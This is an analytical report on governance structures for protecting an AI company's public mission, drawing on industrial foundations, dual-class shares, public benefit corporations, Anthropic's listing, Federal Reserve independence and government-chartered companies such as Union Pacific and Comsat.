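Owners got around guardians by moving the valuable asset elsewhere, buying out or wearing down the person under protection, changing the rules on who could serve, or withholding payment. They hardly ever abolished a guardian outright. Anthropic's Trust is better placed than the Ben & Jerry's board to stop an asset transfer, because directors it elects would vote on it. The fourth seat matters here too, since three Trust directors out of six could block a sale of assets but could not remove a chief executive who was quietly moving work elsewhere.

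OpenAI's board had even stronger voting power in November 2023 and still lost, because the staff could leave within days. Hershey's factories and the Guardian's endowment could not leave, so votes and money are less reassuring for an AI company than they look in the table.

These six cases are limited evidence. Murdoch was the owner in two of them, the Scott Trust has never faced an outside investor, and owners who quietly ignore guardians seldom make the news. The Scott Trust and the Hershey trust each had both votes and money, so it is unclear from their history which of the two protected them.

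## Whether protecting a mission costs a company money

The Scott Trust and the Hershey trust never had to raise money on the scale that AI requires. According to The Tech Portal, by the time Anthropic listed its shares, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. If investors pay much less for shares in a company with a protected mission, that company will struggle to keep up with rivals.

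The longest record on this question comes from northern Europe, where industrial foundations have controlled large companies for more than a century.

### How industrial foundations hold control

A founder usually creates an industrial foundation by giving it the company's shares, and cannot take them back. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen 2018), companies owned by these foundations accounted for about 5 percent of Danish employment but half of Danish research spending and 70 percent of the stock market's value. Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has led most of the research on these companies.

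Four well-known companies divide capital and votes in different ways:

| Company | Foundation's share of the capital | Who has most of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | 28.1 percent | The foundation, with 77.3 percent |
| Carlsberg (beer) | A little under a third | The foundation, with about three-quarters |
| Bosch (engineering) | About 94 percent | A separate body of trustees, with 93 percent |
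| Zeiss (optics) | All of it | The foundation |

The Novo Nordisk figures come from *Value creation*, part of the company's annual report. The foundation owns all of the A shares through a holding company. Each A share has ten votes, and each B share, the kind that trades on the stock exchange, has one. The figures imply that A shares make up about 24 percent of the stock. This structure leaves Novo Nordisk a lot of room to raise money, but not unlimited room. If the foundation bought none of the new shares, the company could issue roughly 1.7 B shares for every existing share before the foundation lost its majority of the votes.

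The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* set out how the foundation must use its votes. The foundation's first purpose is to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. Medical research, diabetes hospitals and other scientific and social causes come after that. The directors must prevent any sale of the A shares, and they must build up reserves so that the foundation can buy stock when the companies raise capital. The board can change these purposes only by unanimous vote.

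The foundation's directors can give up control only if Novo Nordisk or Novonesis needs new capital or a merger to stay competitive internationally, and only with a two-thirds vote and the Danish authorities' consent. The drafters evidently expected that keeping control might one day limit growth, and they let the foundation choose growth in that case.

Carlsberg has already faced a milder form of that conflict. The Carlsberg Foundation once had to own most of the company's capital as well as most of its votes. In 2007 it dropped the requirement to own most of the capital so that Carlsberg could issue shares to help buy the brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The Danish academy of sciences appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's board, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors elect their successors.

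The Bosch foundation collects most of the dividends but has no votes. Thomsen thinks this is because the state of Baden-Württemberg gives foundations a tax exemption only if they stay out of management. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Zeiss foundation in 1889, and its statute forbids it to sell its shares. Zeiss has raised outside money by listing a subsidiary that makes medical devices.

Officials supervise these foundations, but not their business judgment. In Denmark a government agency checks that a foundation obeys the law and its own charter. It can demand information, send in an auditor and even replace the board, though it rarely does. In Germany the states approve foundations' charters. The attorneys general who watch OpenAI's charity have a similar role, except that California also negotiated specific safety terms.

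Industrial foundations are rare in the United States because federal tax law since 1969 has generally limited a private foundation, together with people connected to it, to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The rule doesn't cover every charity, but a foundation that stays over the limit can owe a tax of 200 percent of the value of the excess stock.

### Profits, risk and survival

Most studies have found that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others, although the results depend on the comparison. Economic theory predicts that they will do badly, because foundation directors receive a flat fee, keep none of the profits and need not fear a takeover or a shareholder revolt.

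Thomsen and Hansmann (2013), in *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies*, combined data on 121 Danish foundation-owned companies and listed Nordic companies, then matched each foundation-owned company with the one closest in size in the same industry. The listed foundation-owned companies had an average return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything the company owns) of 10.2 percent, against 6.6 percent for their matches. Their returns also varied less, and their shareholders earned about as much as other shareholders. But when the comparison included unlisted companies, the foundation-owned group had the lower return. Some matches were also poor. Carlsberg's counterpart was a much smaller Finnish brewery, and Novo Nordisk had no convincing counterpart.

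A working paper by Børsting, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies*, covered nearly all such companies in Denmark from 2000 to 2012, apart from financial firms. It is less flattering:

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (after interest and tax) | 1.9 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Yearly sales growth | 4.8 percent | 6.7 percent |
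| Debt for each unit of equity | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Børsting and colleagues found no difference in returns once they adjusted for risk, because the foundation-owned companies' earnings were steadier. Large foundation-owned companies did better than other large companies, while small ones did worse than other small companies. The small gap in sales growth compounds, so over 12 years at these rates, a foundation-owned company's sales would rise by 76 percent and another company's by 118 percent.

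Foundation-owned companies seem to last longer than others. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, followed 394 of them and about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies survive past 40 years, against 10 percent of the others. The foundation-owned companies financed 52 percent of their assets with owners' money instead of debt, against 42 percent for the others, which makes it easier to get through a bad year.

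Evidence from Germany suggests that investors may see some cost. Thomsen describes a study by Achleitner and colleagues of 52 announcements that a foundation was changing its stake in a listed company. Share prices rose when foundations were selling but didn't fall significantly when they were buying. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with investors valuing companies somewhat less when foundations control them.

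The Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, among others, helped pay for the project that produced the 2014 paper, and the Carlsberg Foundation funds a newer one, *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. The researchers have also published unfavourable results, so the funding is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing their work.

### Why strong companies may get foundations

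Founders are unlikely to set up a foundation to preserve a failing company. Many do it only when they are thinking about succession, perhaps 30 years after starting the business, so companies that collapsed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned.

Thomsen and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking only at companies that had already reached 30. Of these, 80 percent of the ordinary companies no longer existed by the age of 60, against 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. That gap could appear even if foundations had no effect. In an invented example, 100 companies reach the age of 30. Twenty are strong, with a 70 percent chance of surviving to 60, and 80 are weak, with a 10 percent chance. If the founders of ten strong companies set up foundations, 70 percent of the foundation-owned companies would survive, but only about 17 percent of the other 90.

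Companies that switch to foundation ownership provide a better test. Thomsen reports that he and Johan Kuhn compared such companies with similar ones that hadn't switched, and found no significant change in performance afterwards. This suggests that foundation ownership neither helps nor hurts performance much. But such switches are rare, and a study of only a few could easily miss a modest effect.

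The same selection limits how far the record applies to AI companies. Thomsen and colleagues write that foundation ownership suits companies with enough equity and cash flow to pay for much of their own expansion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending commitments are many times its yearly sales. For a company in that position, the slower growth of foundation-owned companies matters more than their similar profitability.

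### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, lost its lead in the obesity market to Eli Lilly. The foundation intervened in May 2025, and the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, lost his job, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings' Assets Fell 34% in 2025 As Its Namesake Drugmaker Struggled* (2026).

The foundation then sought a more extensive change to the board than the directors, who proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping the rest. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree. Chair Helge Lund and six other directors said they would not stand again, and the company cited the foundation's majority of the votes as a reason to call an election.

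Shareholders elected four new directors on 14 November. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and already chaired the foundation. Right after the meeting, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Norway's state investment fund, which owned 1.6 percent, abstained on Sørensen in November and planned to do so again the following March, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Sørensen's supporters held 77.3 percent of the votes, so the fund's abstention could not affect the result.

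The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) wanted Sørensen to serve for two or three years, help the new management regain "growth momentum" and find a successor. These are the aims of an impatient shareholder. The foundation also had a lot of money at stake, as its holding company's assets fell from €142 billion to €93 billion during 2025, mostly because Novo Nordisk's shares dropped.

None of this broke the foundation's deed, whose first purpose is the success of the business. But it shows that control by a charity does not by itself put patients or the public ahead of commercial results. It also qualifies the idea that foundations are patient owners. Thomsen and colleagues had earlier found that losses led to management departures more often at foundation-owned companies than at family-owned ones.

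Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said that she would never have done what Sørensen did, and that the affair had confirmed her foundation's choice to go the opposite way (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Sørensen himself told investors that what he had done was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want" in the long run, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*.

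Some evidence supports Schultz. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* found that foundation-owned companies perform better when there is more distance between the foundation and the company, for example when few people sit on both boards. Sørensen's double role and the overlap between OpenAI's two boards both reduce that distance.

Among the bodies that protect AI companies' missions, the OpenAI Foundation most resembles the Danish industrial foundations. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants depend on the company's success. Anthropic's trustees own no stake and have no similar reason to push for growth. Industrial foundations have a good financial record, but they seldom wanted their companies to give up large profits, so that record is of little use in estimating what the Trust would cost investors.

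### What investors pay for shares with weak votes

Research on dual-class companies deals more directly with how investors view shares that give them little control. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, studies 3,290 American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. The proportion with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent to about 35 percent. Since 2015 the growth has been strongest among technology companies.

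The paper concludes that the evidence on whether unequal votes lower a company's value is still inconclusive. One reason is that the effect seems to change as a company ages. Adams and Ferreira describe work by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, who paired 563 dual-class companies with similar companies that had equal votes. They compared the companies using Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, Tobin's q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14 percent. The premium lasted for around six years and then became a discount.

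Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium. Anthropic fits that group, since Dario Amodei is 43 and Daniela Amodei is 39. If it followed the average pattern, investors would begin to mark its shares down in about 2033, when the founders might still hold their majority. But the pattern is an average, and few if any of the companies behind it had trustees with no financial stake who elected most of the board.

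An older study of 1990s listings found a discount from the start. Many dual-class companies then were parts of larger groups, and few were young technology companies, which may explain the difference. Companies that investors are eager to buy may also be able to demand unequal votes, in which case their high prices would be a cause of the structure, not a result.

Unequal votes don't seem to keep chief executives in office much longer. Aran, Broughman and Pollman found that the typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at others. Takeovers, which were half as common at dual-class companies, accounted for the whole gap. Boards replaced chief executives at about the same rate in both groups. This is mildly reassuring for investors worried about poor business performance, but it doesn't address neglect of a public mission.

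### Listed public benefit corporations

Probably no more than a few dozen public benefit corporations have listed their shares, and most are tiny compared with Anthropic. Laureate Education, which runs universities, was the first to go public, in 2017. The insurer Lemonade, the egg producer Vital Farms, the online course provider Coursera and the shoe company Allbirds followed in 2020 and 2021.

The results of listed PBCs vary too much to support a general claim. AppHarvest, which grew vegetables indoors, listed in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023. Allbirds shares fell more than 90 percent below their offer price within three years. But both companies had serious business problems, and many ordinary companies that listed in the same boom also collapsed. A fair test would need a matched group like the one Cremers and colleagues built for dual-class companies, and there are hardly enough listed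 PBCs to make one.

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, provides better evidence because it was already listed when it became a public benefit corporation in 2021. About 99 percent of the votes cast were in favour, so its shareholders evidently did not expect the change to cost them much. That is reasonable, given how lenient the duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others is.

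xAI, which dropped the form in 2024, is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 without a mission guardian. Elon Musk owned about 42 percent of the economic value and controlled more than 80 percent of the votes. Investors still valued the company at $1.77 trillion, so they were willing to accept very little control even when nobody offered them a mission in return.

### What Anthropic's share price can show

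Investors had a similar choice when Anthropic listed in November 2026, with a trust and a PBC purpose as well as founder control. The company first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then sold more shares than planned at $83. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, its market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, about a sixth above its value at the offer price.

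Anthropic's structure did not stop it from raising $107 billion, $26 billion of it through a private placement and the rest through its public offering. The placement is weaker evidence than the public offering, because its buyers included Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and Alphabet, which earn money when AI companies buy chips and computing.

The price doesn't measure how much more investors would have paid for the same company without the Trust or the founders' special share. If the structure had lowered the price by 5 percent, it would have cost Anthropic's owners about $79 billion. But without that discount, the company could have raised the same $81 billion in the public sale by selling about 50 million fewer shares, less than 0.3 percent of the total. A discount of that size would hardly affect its ability to compete.

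Nobody could detect a discount for Anthropic's governance from the share price alone, because uncertainty about the company's future profits is far larger than any plausible effect of its governance. Morningstar estimated that a share was worth $92, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

A small discount could also mean either that investors believe safety and profit mostly go together, as Anthropic says, or that they expect the trustees never to block anything profitable. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure that the company's systems were safe, and the shares rose anyway. Hershey's share price reflected the cost of public intervention only after the attorney general had stopped the sale, and Anthropic's investors have not yet had to price in a veto by the Trust.

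## Whether public control stays independent: the Federal Reserve's record

Under a Federal Reserve-style charter, public appointees would hold the deciding votes and investors could not remove them. But companies could still try to win them over, and a President could try to push them out. The Federal Reserve has faced both kinds of pressure for more than a century, and has resisted them better when setting interest rates than when supervising banks.

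### Independent central banks and inflation

Politicians facing an election favor low interest rates, which create jobs quickly and raise prices later. Workers and businesses come to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets inflation without lasting extra jobs. Officials who never face an election can more credibly promise stable prices.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who later joined OpenAI's board, tested this idea in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence, with 4 the highest score, and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Five of the countries show the pattern:

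| Country | Independence score | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0 percent |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2 percent |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1 percent |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5 percent |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6 percent |

Over 33 years at those rates, German prices would rise to about 2.7 times their starting level and Spanish prices to about 15 times. Alesina and Summers found no link between independence and growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to bring slower growth or higher unemployment.

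Later research weakened this result. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where financial firms strongly opposed inflation, their influence produced both low inflation and an independent central bank. If so, copying the law that makes a central bank independent would achieve little without similar support from financial firms. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) compared inflation across countries from 1973 to 1994 and found that central bank independence explained little of the variation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade.

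Legal independence can also differ from independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, how often the head of the central bank changed was a better predictor of inflation.

Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found that published results exaggerated the effect of central bank independence on inflation, but that an effect remained after they corrected for this. In a separate study of more than 100 countries, they found a significant effect in only a minority of them. But Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, especially in democracies.

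Together, these studies suggest that independence helps somewhat, mainly where politicians respect it. Turkey is an example of what can happen when they don't. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three heads of the central bank between 2019 and 2021. Inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022, although energy prices also contributed.

A President can influence a central bank without dismissing anyone. Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chair, for easier money before the 1972 election, and persuaded him even though Burns was protected from removal. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, studied the effect of such pressure using records of Presidents' meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices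 by more than 7 percent.

### Directors with ties to the banks

Goldman Sachs came under the Federal Reserve's supervision in September 2008, when it became a bank holding company during the financial crisis. At the time, Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board as a Class C director. Class C directors represent the public and cannot own bank stock, but Friedman also sat on Goldman's board and owned its shares.

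The New York Fed asked the Board of Governors for a waiver. In December, before the Board had answered, Friedman bought another 37,300 Goldman shares. The Board granted the waiver in January 2009. Friedman also led the search for the New York Fed's next president, and the job went to William Dudley, a former chief economist at Goldman. Friedman resigned in May, days after The Wall Street Journal reported the share purchases, and said he had followed the rules.

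Nobody showed that Friedman had swayed a decision in Goldman's favour. The waiver was the more serious failure, because the Board set aside its conflict-of-interest rule when the rule mattered most.

Congress then ordered a review by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO reported in October 2011 that at least 18 current and former Reserve Bank directors had ties to institutions that used the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes. Directors did not decide who received the loans, but the GAO warned that such ties could damage the Reserve Banks' reputation. It recommended clear procedures for waivers, bylaws that spell out directors' role in bank supervision, and a wider search for director candidates.

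Many Reserve Bank directors still come from finance, 41 percent in 2024 according to Katz and Miran, who wrote that no other industry has this kind of direct control over its regulator. "Control" is too strong a word, since the directors who represent banks no longer vote on a Reserve Bank's president, but the arrangement still looks bad when a director's own bank fails.

### Silicon Valley Bank

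Silicon Valley Bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, was a director of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised it, until the day the bank closed.

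Michael Barr, then the Board's vice chair for supervision, published the Federal Reserve's own review seven weeks later. It gave four causes:

- The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021.
- Supervisors did not make the bank fix the problems they had found. It had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.
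- Looser rules after a 2018 law, and a less assertive approach to supervision, made the supervisors' work harder.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The staff spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when the bank failed.

No published investigation has shown that Becker's seat protected his bank. Katz and Miran repeat a report that the San Francisco Fed kept him on its board in late 2022 because removing him might have alarmed the market. His lobbying is easier to document. In 2015 he asked Congress to exempt banks the size of his from stricter rules, and the 2018 law largely did so. The industry seems to have influenced supervision more through Congress and the general attitude towards banks than through one director.

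The rules that followed were weaker than the review suggested they should be. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements, the owners' money they must have to absorb losses, by about 16 percent overall. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 Barr said the increase for the largest banks would be about 9 percent. The increase had not taken effect when he gave up the supervision post in February 2025. He stayed on as a governor, and said that a dispute over whether President Trump could remove him from the supervision post would distract the Federal Reserve.

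His successor, Michelle Bowman, told examiners to focus on serious financial risks and planned to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30 percent. She has a point about priorities, since examiners had cited Silicon Valley Bank for many failings without stopping the one that destroyed it. But supervision changes direction with the President, even though governors have 14-year terms.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

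In August 2025 Trump became the first President to try to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook. William Pulte, who runs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had accused her of mortgage fraud for describing homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her primary residence in 2021, before she joined the Board. Cook, whose term runs until 2038, sued, and the courts kept her in office.

Cook denies the accusation. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, calls the description of the Georgia property an "isolated notation" and says she had told the same lender it was a vacation home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026). CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook pushes back on Trump firing threat* reports that he also says neither Pulte nor the White House has alleged that the description got her a better interest rate.

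The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling left Trump free to try again to dismiss Cook once he had given her notice and a chance to respond. On 5 August the White House sent her the allegations and gave her three weeks to answer. It later appointed a committee of three people, all of whom work for the administration, to hold a hearing. One of them, Trump's chief economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said there was cause to dismiss her, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case Against Fed Governor*.

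PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased". The hearing is now due on 14 December, and Cook will not attend without major changes, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*. She is still a governor more than 15 months after Trump first tried to dismiss her. But she has spent that time defending herself, and her colleagues have seen what can happen to a governor who disagrees with the President.

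### How the Supreme Court separated the Fed from other agencies

The Court decided Cook's case on the same day as that of Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

| | Trump v. Slaughter | Trump v. Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's stated reason | Her service did not fit his priorities | She may have made false statements about mortgages |
| Vote | 6–3 for Trump | 5–4 for Cook |
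| Result | The President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will | The President needs cause, and must first give notice and hear a response |

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to dismiss those who use it. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates and penalises companies, and sues them on the government's behalf. An agency that enforces a federal law against private parties uses executive power, he wrote, with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause.

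In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts relied on the history of the early national banks to treat the Federal Reserve differently. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that even the "suspicion" of political manipulation could destroy confidence in a public bank. The Supreme Court therefore read "cause" as a substantial hurdle. Courts must ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the President really thinks the governor unfit or simply wants someone "more congenial", so Trump's remark that Cook is "an automatic no vote" on lower interest rates could hurt his case.

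The Court has not decided whether the mortgage allegations amount to cause. If courts accept weak evidence about private conduct, a President could find a reason to dismiss almost anyone. The ruling that judges can keep a governor in office during a lawsuit may matter as much as the definition of cause, because without it a governor could win the case after several years and still have missed the votes held in the meantime.

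Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. In her dissent in Cook's case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" (Talking Points Memo). Justice Elena Kagan raised the same problem from the other side in 2025, when she wrote that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same foundations as other agencies' (Axios, *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed*, 2025). The objection is strong because the Federal Reserve also enforces rules against banks in a way the First Bank never did. But three of the four dissenters in Cook's case objected mainly that the Court was deciding too much too early, so they might still accept the exception.

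### Whether Congress could protect an AI body

Dozens of other agencies have protection like the FTC's, which is now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. An AI agency could not rely on the early banks' history as the Federal Reserve does, but Congress has several possible designs:

- **A licensing agency:** A body that could block models, write binding rules or fine companies would be using executive power. Protection from removal would almost certainly fail.
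- **The Federal Reserve itself:** Congress might think of giving it the job, but the Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting the Federal Reserve could take on new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". AI safety tests fit that description.
- **A fact-finding body for Congress:** The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. The GAO is a working example. Its head serves 15 years, and the President cannot dismiss that person. A similar body could investigate AI companies and report on them, but not enforce anything.
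- **Public directors inside a company:** The Court noted that some organisations with federal charters, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, do not necessarily hold government power. An AI company with a few public directors might count as one of them. A company whose board the President mostly appointed might not, because in a 1995 case about the railway company Amtrak the Court treated such a company as part of the government for purposes of free speech.
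- **A private body under a federal supervisor:** Its own governors could have protection, as in Thomas's design, but the President could dismiss the officials who supervise it.

The fact-finding body has the firmest legal basis and the least power.

An AI agency that loses its independence could leave the public worse off than having no agency. When the Supreme Court strikes down protection from removal, it usually leaves the rest of the law in place. Congress might create a seven-member AI commission with power to block releases, expecting 14-year terms to keep it independent. If a court later struck down only the members' protection from removal, the President could replace all seven at once and control every release. Congress could guard against this by writing into the law that the power to block releases ends if the protection does.

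### The case against independence

Katz and Miran think independence has left the Federal Reserve answerable to nobody. They blame the Fed for the worst inflation in four decades and point out that no Fed leader lost a job over it, although two resigned in 2021 over their personal trading. Mary Daly still led the San Francisco Fed a year after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Katz and Miran also object that a vague mandate lets officials choose their own goals. In 2020 the Fed decided, without asking Congress, to let inflation run above 2 percent for a while to make up for earlier shortfalls.

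Besides letting the President dismiss Fed governors at will, the proposal would cut their terms to eight years and bar them from executive branch jobs for four years after leaving. To balance the President's greater power, all 12 Reserve Bank presidents would vote on interest rates, giving them a 12 to 7 majority over the Fed governors. The President could also dismiss the Reserve Bank presidents, but boards chosen by state governors would pick their replacements.

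The two had criticised officials for moving freely between the White House and the Federal Reserve, and Miran later made such a move himself. In September 2025 he joined the Board of Governors while on leave from his job as chair of the President's Council of Economic Advisers. At his first meeting, he was the only member to vote for a larger interest rate cut.

The main reply is that politicians have a worse record of controlling inflation, as Nixon's pressure on Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns and Turkey's dismissals of central bank governors suggest. The Federal Reserve was slow to react to inflation in 2021, but then raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5 percent in 16 months, which few elected politicians would have wanted to do. Inflation fell from 9.1 percent in June 2022 to about 3 percent a year later. Congress can also change the Federal Reserve's goals or protections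 whenever it has the votes.

This reply is much stronger for interest rates than for supervision, since voters learned of supervisors' unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed.

### What carries over to a body with a vaguer goal

An AI overseer would face a problem like the one that justifies independent central banks. If the government promises to block any model that fails a safety test, officials will want to make an exception once a company has spent billions on a model and warns that a foreign rival is about to overtake it. Companies that expect exceptions will prepare less carefully. Officials with secure jobs would find it easier to refuse, although the inflation studies cannot show how much safer the models would be.

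The vagueness of "safety" also strengthens Katz and Miran's objection. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the overseer specific duties that outsiders can check, even though nobody can measure safety itself.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests one such duty. The bank's supervisors knew about many weaknesses but had to decide each time whether to press harder. An AI law could make action the default. For example, a company that had not fixed a serious finding within 60 days would have to stop using the model unless the overseers voted publicly to give it more time. The overseers could also publish the number of overdue findings at each company without revealing how to exploit them.

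Friedman's case suggests that rules on conflicts of interest should allow no waivers once a problem has arisen. Such rules would be harder to apply in AI than in banking, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Congress could require appointees to sell those shares before they start. It could also compensate them for the tax on the sale, since a candidate with a large gain might otherwise refuse the job.

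The Supreme Court's rulings make it sensible to separate testing from enforcement. A protected body that works for Congress could test models and publish its conclusions, while an agency under the President decided whether to block the models. The President could still approve a model that had failed its tests, but the public would know before the next election.

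## How government-chartered companies and golden shares have worked

The Federal Reserve's owners have almost no stake in its profits, so its record is little evidence of how public appointees would fare against shareholders who want higher returns. Governments have also taken board seats or vetoes in companies that sell to customers for profit.

Congress has several times chartered such a company and let the President choose a minority of its directors:

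| Company | Business | Directors chosen by the President | Share of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific (from 1864) | Railway | 5 of 20 | 25 percent |
| Comsat (from 1962) | Satellites | 3 of 15 | 20 percent |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Mortgages | 5 of 18 at each | 28 percent |

### Union Pacific: directors who did not stop the looting

Congress chartered the Union Pacific in 1862 to build part of the first railway across the country. The charter authorised $100 million of stock and promised $16,000 to $48,000 of public support per mile, according to American Heritage's *It Was Bad Last Time Too*. Two years later Congress raised the number of government directors from two to five. These directors could not own the railway's stock. At least one of them sat on every committee, and they had to answer the Interior Secretary's questions about the work.

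The railway's managers still found a way to pay themselves. As PBS describes it, the scheme worked in four steps:

1. Thomas Durant, who ran the company, paid an associate, Herbert Hoxie, to bid for the construction work. Nobody else got the chance to bid.
2. The company accepted Hoxie's offer unanimously.
3. Hoxie signed the contract over to Durant, who transferred it to Crédit Mobilier, a construction company that belonged to a select group of investors.
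4. The Union Pacific then paid Crédit Mobilier with money from government bonds and outside investors.

A federal commission estimated in 1888 that insiders made $23.3 million from the construction alone, *Trains* reports. That is about $22,400 for each of the railway's 1,038 miles, more than the lowest per-mile rate of public support. The History.com article *Crédit Mobilier* puts the fraud at more than $44 million.

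Oakes Ames, a congressman who had invested in the scheme, sold cheap Crédit Mobilier shares to colleagues who could have asked questions about it. The House investigated the charges in 1873 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Credit Mobilier Investigation*) and censured, among others, James Brooks, a congressman who was also a government director of the railway and held his shares in his son-in-law's name.

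The five directors could not outvote the other fifteen, but they could have warned the government. The arrangement failed because nobody in Washington pressed them for information and at least one of them had a stake in the scheme.

### Comsat: a useful tie-breaker with little else to do

The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, was America's partner in Intelsat, the international satellite network. Its 1962 charter, in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, describes it as a company "for profit" that is not a government agency. The charter lets Congress change the terms at any time.

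Telephone and telegraph companies elected six of Comsat's directors, other stockholders elected six, and the President appointed three to represent the public (White House, 1975). The telephone companies owned undersea cables that competed with satellites, so they had a reason to slow Comsat down. If the two groups of owners split evenly, the President's appointees would decide. That role mattered less after AT&T, the largest telephone company, sold its stake in the early 1970s.

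The President's first choices were Clark Kerr, who ran the University of California, the union leader George Meany, and Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors. Donner was still on the board in 1975, when the White House reappointed him for two more years. He may have been a good director, but as an experienced industrialist he was unlikely to see the business very differently from the directors the owners had chosen.

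Comsat launched its first commercial satellite in 1965, and more than 100 countries eventually used the network. Government agencies probably did more than the three public directors to hold the company to its purpose. The State Department guided its dealings with other governments, and the Federal Communications Commission regulated its prices and ordered it to cut them in 1975. The public directors did not stop Comsat from expanding beyond satellites, and by 1995 it controlled a company that owned a basketball team and an ice hockey team.

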